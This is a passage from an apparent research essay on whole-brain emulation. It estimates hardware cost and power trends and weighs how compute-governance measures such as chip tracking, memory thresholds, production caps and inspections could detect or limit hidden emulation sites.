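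Falling prices would also change who has a reason to build a farm. An hour of emulated work costs at least $20,000 on H100s, about 500 times what an average American employee earns in an hour. If the whole cost fell in line with the 49% annual improvement Epoch AI reports, emulated labour would match that wage in about 16 years. If it fell only as fast as memory per dollar has improved, it would take 47 years. A site could therefore become hard to find long before anyone would build one to sell ordinary labour.

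### How the 2008 forecasts turned out

Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar extrapolation in 2008. They fitted curves to past computer prices to estimate when $1 million would buy enough hardware for one emulation. For processing, they gave a cautious date based on ordinary computers and an optimistic one based on supercomputers.

| Level of detail | Enough memory | Enough processing, cautious | Enough processing, optimistic |
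|---|---|---|---|
| Population model, 10^15 FLOP/s | By 2008 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Spiking network, 10^18 FLOP/s | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology, 10^22 FLOP/s | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Metabolome, 10^25 FLOP/s | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 |

The cautious forecast has been fairly accurate so far. In 2023, $1 million would have bought 33 H100s, which together perform 2.2 × 10^15 operations per second on 32-bit numbers. That is about twice the forecast, and including the cost of servers and networks narrows the gap.

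In 2025, $1 million bought 38 H100s, with about 1/400 of the computing speed that the optimistic forecast gave for 2019. Part of the error seems to be a slip. The optimistic column appears to start from the speed of Roadrunner, a supercomputer that reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, without accounting for its price of about $100 million. The formula in Sandberg and Bostrom's appendix includes that price, and using it moves the date for a spiking network from 2019 to 2026 and the date for electrophysiology from 2033 to 2041.

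Even the corrected formula overestimated supercomputer performance. It predicted that a $600 million machine in 2024 would perform 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a leading supercomputer, and El Capitan, which entered service that year, performs 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The prediction was about 75 times too high, or 50 times after allowing for inflation.

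The memory forecast also failed. Storing a spiking network for $1 million in 2019 would have required memory at 12.5 cents per gigabyte. Ordinary server memory, at an assumed $4 per gigabyte, costs about 30 times as much, and an H100's memory costs $325 per gigabyte, including the processor. Sandberg and Bostrom had found that memory per dollar rose tenfold every 4.8 years, or 1.6-fold a year, and assumed this would continue. Their mistake is a good reason to doubt the fastest column in the table of shrinking loads.

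The 2008 roadmap also predicted that processing would be a more serious obstacle than memory, while Zanichelli and colleagues now find that memory and the links between chips run short first. The roadmap did warn that memory capacity was growing faster than the speed at which it could be read, and that emulations might therefore need many small processors, each with its own memory.

### How far can efficiency improve?

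Heat is the main physical obstacle. In a 2004 study cited by Sandberg and Bostrom, DeBenedictis projected trends in existing chip technology and concluded that heat would become the main problem for highly parallel computers, though not for at least 10 to 20 years. A possible exception was machines that mostly store data, which can stay dense and cool. Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that this would help emulations, because they expected a program to update most of its data at every step. But an event-driven program doesn't update most synapses at any given moment, so the exception may apply.

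The same study argued that computers could eventually deliver 5 to 8 trillion operations per second for each dollar spent per year, including electricity. Today's figure is 5 to 8 billion, about 1,000 times less, based on a price of $20,000 to $28,000 an hour for 20,000 H100s. If computing and memory costs both fell 1,000-fold, an hour of emulation would cost $20 to $28, less than the average American hourly wage.

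Thermodynamics allows much larger gains. The Landauer limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. Conventional circuits discard bits at nearly every step of a calculation. If one 32-bit operation erases 10,000 bits, which is a rough assumption, it must use at least

10,000 × 3 × 10^-21 J = 3 × 10^-17 J

An H100 uses about 2 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP, including its share of the facility's energy, so efficiency could in principle rise by a factor of about 700,000. At that limit, an emulation running at 10^22 FLOP/s would draw 300 kilowatts. One that tracked small molecules throughout every cell, at 10^25 FLOP/s, would draw 300 megawatts and still be easy to detect.

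Real chips will stop improving well before they reach the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit, because charging wires and switching transistors reliably take far more energy. Reversible circuits, which avoid discarding bits, could in theory go below this minimum, but in 2008 the best of them still released about 100 times that much heat. Sandberg and Bostrom list other possible replacements for today's chips, such as superconducting circuits, which switch quickly on little power but only work when extremely cold.

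The brain itself is the strongest evidence that much smaller machines are possible. A brain uses 20 watts, so 10 megawatts could power half a million of them. Sandberg and Bostrom say the open question is whether people can build hardware that emulates a brain at an affordable price in the foreseeable future. But the brain's 20 watts are a poor guide to how much power an emulation would need if it had to calculate a cell's chemistry.

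A copy below 10 megawatts looks likely, since the B300 already provides most of the improvement needed if programmers can use its memory efficiently. A 1-megawatt copy needs a 26-fold improvement, which is within the 10- to 100-fold saving that Sandberg expects from special-purpose hardware. A 100-kilowatt copy needs more than a 100-fold saving, so it would probably also require better software. Fitting 1,000 copies, or one emulation at 10^22 FLOP/s, into 10 megawatts would require efficiency to improve thousands of times over. Physics doesn't rule out such improvements, but they would depend on a technology that nobody has yet built at scale, and the dates in the table are too speculative to plan around.

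Cheaper chips would not necessarily be more energy-efficient. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that if engineers can no longer shrink components, mass production could still lower prices. More people could then afford a farm, but each copy would draw as much power as before, so satellites could find the farm just as easily.

### Software could shrink a farm suddenly

Better software takes effect as soon as someone installs it. If it cut the computing needed per copy tenfold, an operator with enough chips for one copy might be able to run ten the next day, and no new equipment would arrive for anyone to notice. A tenfold reduction equals nearly seven years of hardware progress at g = 1.4 and almost 13 years at g = 1.2.

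Event-driven updating is an example. Combined with compression, it reduces the estimate for one emulation from 270 megawatts to 26. The 26-megawatt figure already includes this saving, so applying it again would count it twice. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most software for simulating brains on GPUs still lacks event-driven operations, and that Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to adapt because their state changes continuously.

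Further compression might be possible. An emulation that learns needs about 20 bytes, or 160 bits, for each synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom cite theoretical estimates of how much information a synapse can store, which range from a quarter of a bit to 5 bits. At 5 bits each:

170 × 10^12 synapses × 5 bits ÷ 8 = 1.06 × 10^14 bytes ≈ 106 terabytes

This would fit in the memory of 1,330 H100s. The true minimum is probably higher, because the estimates only cover what a synapse can store long term, and a running program also has to keep track of its recent activity.

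Compression alone would not get the emulation down to 1,330 chips, because simulating its five-compartment neurons would still take the computing power of nearly 8,000. If research showed that one compartment per neuron was enough, the neurons and event-driven synapses would need 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 1,800 H100s at full speed, and the site would draw 2.3 megawatts. That would put an emulation running on chips already on sale well below the satellite limit. But nobody has shown that a person's memories would survive this simplification, and real programs would need more chips because they never run at full speed.

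Discoveries in neuroscience could have an even larger effect. If researchers believed that each neuron needed 10,000 compartments and then found that five were enough, the computation for the neurons would fall by a factor of 2,000, as much as about 23 years of hardware progress at a factor of 1.4 per year. They could also find that an emulation needs more detail than expected, which would delay the dates by decades.

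Sandberg and Bostrom argue that programmers waste computing power because they expect faster machines soon. If chips stopped improving, writing efficient programs would become more worthwhile. Farms might therefore keep shrinking through better software even after hardware progress stops.

### Fixed thresholds and shrinking buildings

Compute thresholds are measured in chips or operations per second, but detection limits are measured in megawatts, so a facility at a fixed threshold becomes harder to find as chips become more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a method stops working the "enforcement breaking point".

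Several proposed agreements on AI set thresholds for computing capacity. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s and prohibit facilities above 10^19. Aguirre would set both limits ten times higher. Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of chips equivalent to 16 H100s. The table converts these thresholds to facility power, using 10^15 FLOP/s and 1.3 kilowatts per H100. The last column is based on the assumption that computing per watt improves by a factor of 1.4 a year.

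| Threshold | H100s | Facility power on H100s | Facility power ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 21 kW | 0.7 kW |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 130 kW | 4.5 kW |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 45 kW |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 13 MW | 450 kW |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 130 MW | 4.5 MW |

Satellites can't reliably find sites at the three lowest thresholds, even if the sites run on H100s. A facility at 10^20 FLOP/s is easy to see now but would drop below 10 megawatts in under eight years. A 10-megawatt building that holds 7,700 H100s now would hold the equivalent of about 220,000 in ten years. Koopmanschap and Barten add that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for dangerous AI, so regulators may have to lower their thresholds just as small sites become harder to find.

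Emulations might stay above these thresholds for longer than they stay visible to satellites. Suppose memory per watt improves by a factor of 1.2 a year and computing per watt by 1.4. After ten years, one compressed emulation would need only 4.2 megawatts, but the chips holding its memory would have the computing power of about 93,000 H100s. A law requiring registration above 10,000 H100-equivalents would cover the site, even though satellites could no longer reliably find it.

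## What could still be enforced once an emulation fits in a small room?

Even if one emulation needed only a rack of servers, governments could still monitor the chips they know about and track new ones from the factory. They would probably no longer be able to find chips that someone had already hidden. How much that matters depends on whether the rule is meant to protect wages or to prevent mistreatment.

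### Three enforcement tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be monitored. Enforcers then have to keep the monitored chips within the rules, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find undeclared existing chips.

Monitoring known chips still works when violations need less hardware, but it costs more because there are more owners to watch. Inspectors can install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and cut off a building's electricity if they still have doubts. Tracking new chips also still works, because so few companies make them that governments could halt production as a last resort. If much simpler chips became good enough, a small secret factory might be able to make them, but Koopmanschap and Barten reply that the factory would still be larger and easier to find than the room that housed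 its chips. Only the search for hidden chips stops working, since a smaller site gives off weaker signs and resembles more of the buildings around it.

This mostly holds for emulations, but checking what has been declared would raise a new problem. Inspectors can check an AI company's declaration by rerunning part of the computation and comparing the results. Rerunning part of an emulation would create another running copy, and the inspectors would have to decide what to do with it.

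Like Koopmanschap and Barten, Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) recommends that new chips work only if they can prove where they are. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a method in which a chip answers coded messages from servers at known locations. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. Engineers can't add this feature to many of the chips already in use.

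### Ordinary processors

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only AI chips, and leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors to later research. But an emulation might not need AI chips. The Fugaku simulation of a mouse cortex ran entirely on general-purpose processors. American export controls have a similar gap, because they define restricted chips by performance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls can't by themselves stop a buyer from pooling slower chips.

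At present, an emulation on ordinary servers would be easier to see than one on H100s. If each spike at a synapse moves 64 bytes, the compressed emulation, with about 85 trillion synapses, moves 5.4 petabytes per second. Suppose an ordinary server can deliver 60 to 180 gigabytes of scattered data per second:

5.4 PB/s ÷ 60 to 180 GB/s = 30,000 to 90,000 servers

At an assumed kilowatt each, including cooling, they would draw 30 to 90 megawatts, compared with 26 for the H100s. But enforcers will lose this advantage if ordinary processors gain much faster memory. Tracking would then work only if it covered the processors in most offices and homes, which come from more factories and go to far more buyers than AI chips do.

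### The 16-chip threshold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the lowest threshold of any detailed proposal. The draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, is meant to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans, and does not deal with emulations. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. They would update a register of the chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

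The number 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to complete the smallest training run the treaty bans. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues expect enforcers to find clusters of 100,000 chips easily and clusters of 10,000 fairly easily, but are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

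One compressed emulation is far above the limit:

20,000 ÷ 16 = 1,250 times

More efficient chips would not bring the emulation below the treaty's threshold, which is based on computing speed and memory rather than electricity. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, while the compressed emulation needs 1.6 million gigabytes. Storing only 5 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses would still take 83 times the limit, and storing a quarter of a bit per synapse, the lowest theoretical estimate, would take four times the limit. An emulation with a human number of synapses would therefore probably never fall below the threshold, unless it kept its state somewhere that doesn't count toward the limit.

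An emulation could eventually run on about 21 kilowatts, the power drawn by sixteen H100s. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, that could happen 21 years after the H100's generation, or 39 years after it at a factor of 1.2. The law would still require the owner to register the emulation, but inspectors would be looking for a machine that used no more power than a small shop.

By then the threshold would also affect many people who have nothing to do with emulations. If a dollar continues to buy 49% more computing each year, hardware as fast as 16 H100s will cost $3,000 in about 13 years. Governments would have to register home computers or raise the limit on speed. They could raise it without exempting computers that can run emulations if they kept a separate limit on memory.

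### Registering hardware by memory

The treaty's memory limit matches a proposal by Rahman, who was worried about AI training at many small sites. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of a model for a while and sends the others a compressed summary of what changed. Rahman built a simulator from published experiments to estimate what a developer could train if every site stayed below 16 H100-equivalents and had an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection. In the simulation, $1.6 million of hardware was enough to train beyond what the treaty allows, and $31 million was enough to reach the level at which European law requires safety tests. The larger results are uncertain because the simulator's efficiency formulas come from experiments with at most 16 sites and are extrapolated to thousands.

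A limit on speed alone would let a site accumulate memory by using older chips. The A100 can have as much memory as an H100 but has about a third of its speed, so a site could stay within the limit with 50 A100s holding 4,000 gigabytes in total. Rahman estimates that a 1,280-gigabyte memory limit would force a developer to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a large training run by about half. Distributed training would still be possible, but it would involve more people and purchases that could reveal it.

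A memory limit would constrain emulations much more than AI, because a developer can train a smaller AI model to fit the site but can't remove most of an emulation's synapses. Dividing the compressed emulation among sites with 1,280 gigabytes each would take 1,250 sites, with about 69 million neurons per site. If each neuron fired once per second and each spike took 4 bytes and went to only one other site, every site would have to send 2.2 gigabits per second, 22 times what Rahman's connection can carry. Delay would be an even bigger problem, because Rahman assumes 100 milliseconds and some spikes must arrive within 0.1 milliseconds. Waiting for them would slow the emulation to a thousandth of real-time speed.

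The limit counts only accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, so it could miss an emulation running on ordinary servers. Counting all memory would close this gap, but a single large office server can hold more than 1,280 gigabytes. A limit of 100,000 gigabytes for linked machines would exempt most small businesses and still cover an emulation that stored 5 bits per synapse. But many companies with a few dozen large servers would have to register, and inspectors would need a way to distinguish their databases from an emulated brain.

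### Capping production

Governments could also limit how many chips exist. Scher and colleagues would allow a cap on yearly production so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave the treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes national quotas, modelled on American limits on the manufacture of controlled drugs and on OPEC's coordination of oil output. Enforcers could check compliance while there are few factories. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests inspecting factories to check how many chips they make, and using satellite images and electricity records to confirm that a factory has closed.

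A cap on chip production would do little to stop someone from running a single emulation. The 20,000 chips it requires are 0.06% of the 33 million H100-equivalents projected to be sold in 2026. If governments halved production, it would still need only 0.12%. Scarcity would raise prices, but someone willing to spend a billion dollars on one emulated person might keep buying long after universities and hospitals had stopped.

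Slowing the improvement of chips would help more. Rahman assumes that under the treaty, computing per dollar would improve by 6% a year, compared with 37% now. If energy efficiency also improved by only 6% a year, the power needed to run a copy would take 45 years to fall from 14 megawatts on B300 chips to 1 megawatt. At the recent rate for memory, about 20% a year, it would take 14 years. Slower improvement would weaken Hanson's objection that delay makes the arrival of emulations more abrupt, because he assumed that hardware would keep improving during the delay.

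Gaining those extra 31 years would slow progress in everything else that uses computers. Scher and colleagues accept that a complete ban on new AI chips would lose the benefits of the chips' permitted uses, and keep it as a fallback in case tracking fails. That loss is hard to justify for emulations alone when nobody has made one. Barnett's milder proposals look more reasonable: keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few places, and encouraging small customers to rent computing from large data centres instead of buying chips.

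### The odds of discovery

Enforcers might still find a small site through luck, an operator's mistake or an informant, and these chances add up. Suppose each site has a 5% chance of discovery per year, an invented figure, and that the chances are independent:

One site over ten years: 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

At least one of 50 sites in one year: 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Despite the 92% figure, enforcers would find only two or three of the 50 sites in an average year, and about 30 would still be running after ten years.

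The outcome is very different if finding one site leads enforcers to the rest. Rahman expects that inspecting one site of a distributed training operation could produce evidence that exposes the others. In the table, each site runs one copy, and enforcers may find the site at any time during the year. A copy-year is one copy running for one year.

| Sites | Chance of finding at least one in a year | Average time to first discovery | Total running time if each site must be found separately | Total if one discovery exposes all |
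|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19.5 years | 19.5 copy-years | 19.5 copy-years |
| 10 | 40% | 2 years | 195 copy-years | 19.5 copy-years |
| 50 | 92% | 5 months | 975 copy-years | 19.5 copy-years |

An operator gains nothing on average by adding linked sites, because the whole farm lasts for a proportionally shorter time. This gives enforcers a strong reason to investigate suppliers, payments and staff before raiding the first site they find. Similarly, Rahman recommends coordinated inspections of a suspected network because some training methods keep working after individual sites are lost.

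The sites may also share the same protection, such as a building design that looks ordinary or a government that turns inspectors away. Suppose a search method is equally likely to find 10% of these sites each year or never find any. The average is still 5% a year, but the chance of finding at least one of 50 sites in a year drops from 92% to 50%. After ten years it is still about 50%, because more time and more sites don't help if the method doesn't work.

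Enforcers therefore need methods that fail for different reasons. Baker and colleagues list six in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three depend on security features inside chips or on devices installed beside them, so they are of little use until someone has found the chips. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work, which could reveal a hidden site.

Routine inspections would add little. Rahman reports that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities at short notice 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. At that rate, visiting each of 1,325 large data centres once would take more than 70 years.

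### How much evasion can a rule tolerate?

A rule meant to protect wages can still work even if many emulations evade it. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers. If 1,000 hidden copies each worked three times as many hours as a human lawyer, they would add 0.23% to the supply. Even if pay fell by 1% for every 1% of extra supply, lawyers would lose only about 0.2% of their income. At that rate, cutting their pay by 10% would take around 43,000 copies. Running that many on H100s would require about 16 times as many chips as the world is projected to have bought by the end of 2026.

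These numbers are for copies running at real-time speed. A copy running 1,000 times faster could do the work of thousands of people, so an economic rule would have to limit total emulated experience as well as the number of copies. A hundred copies of a rival government's best weapons designer might also help that government more than any effect on wages would suggest.

If emulations can suffer, any evasion of a rule against mistreating them does harm. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger from unmonitored AI chips depends on their absolute number, however small a share of the total they are. If enforcers accounted for 99.9% of the 53 million H100-equivalents projected to be sold by the end of 2026, the missing 53,000 could still run two compressed emulations.

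Imperfect enforcement would still prevent harm, just as laws against kidnapping do even though police don't solve every case. If the yearly chance of discovery rose from 5% to 10%, a hidden copy would run for an average of 9.5 years instead of 19.5. Preventing the theft of emulations might achieve more. Barnett notes that nobody has found a way to prove that every copy of an AI model has been deleted, and an emulation is also a file. As long as a stolen file might still exist, enforcers would have to keep looking for hardware that could run it.

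### The case for global control, and against it

In 2004, Bostrom warned about unrestrained competition and argued that, under some conditions, the only remedy would be a policy coordinated across the whole world. His warning leads to an argument for strict global control, because a country that restricted only its own emulations could not hold out for long. Bostrom calls a world order with one highest decision-making authority a singleton. It could be a world government or an alliance of leading powers able to enforce its rules. A singleton would have to prevent any group of emulations from copying itself so many times that the others could no longer compete.

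A singleton that tracked chips and watched large sites could keep hidden groups too small to outcompete everyone else, even if it missed some single rooms. Enforcement is therefore most plausible when the aim is to prevent a takeover of the economy, which doesn't require finding every copy. To ensure that no copy ever suffers in secret, enforcers would need access to any room that could hold the hardware.

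Scher and colleagues face a similar problem with AI. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". They want to restrict research partly to avoid needing such monitoring, because better algorithms would eventually let ordinary computers run dangerous AI. A similar policy for emulations might have to restrict work on brain-simulation software and perhaps some neuroscience, which would delay medical research.

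Some critics fear that the treaty Scher and colleagues propose would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligent AI. This reply is weaker for emulations, because an authority that alone decided who could be copied might staff its police and inspectorate with copies of a few loyal officials. Having several competing institutions, as Chomanski prefers, would reduce that risk.

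Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would require several parties to approve any enforcement action, and would monitor only projects that use thousands of AI chips. That limit protects ordinary computer users, and monitoring would still cover an emulation that runs on 20,000 H100s today. Once a copy fits in a small room, governments would have to either accept that they will miss some farms or search homes and offices. A government that only wants to protect wages has no reason to search, but one that wants to prevent mistreatment would have to weigh the privacy of everyone it searched against the chance of rescuing captive emulations.
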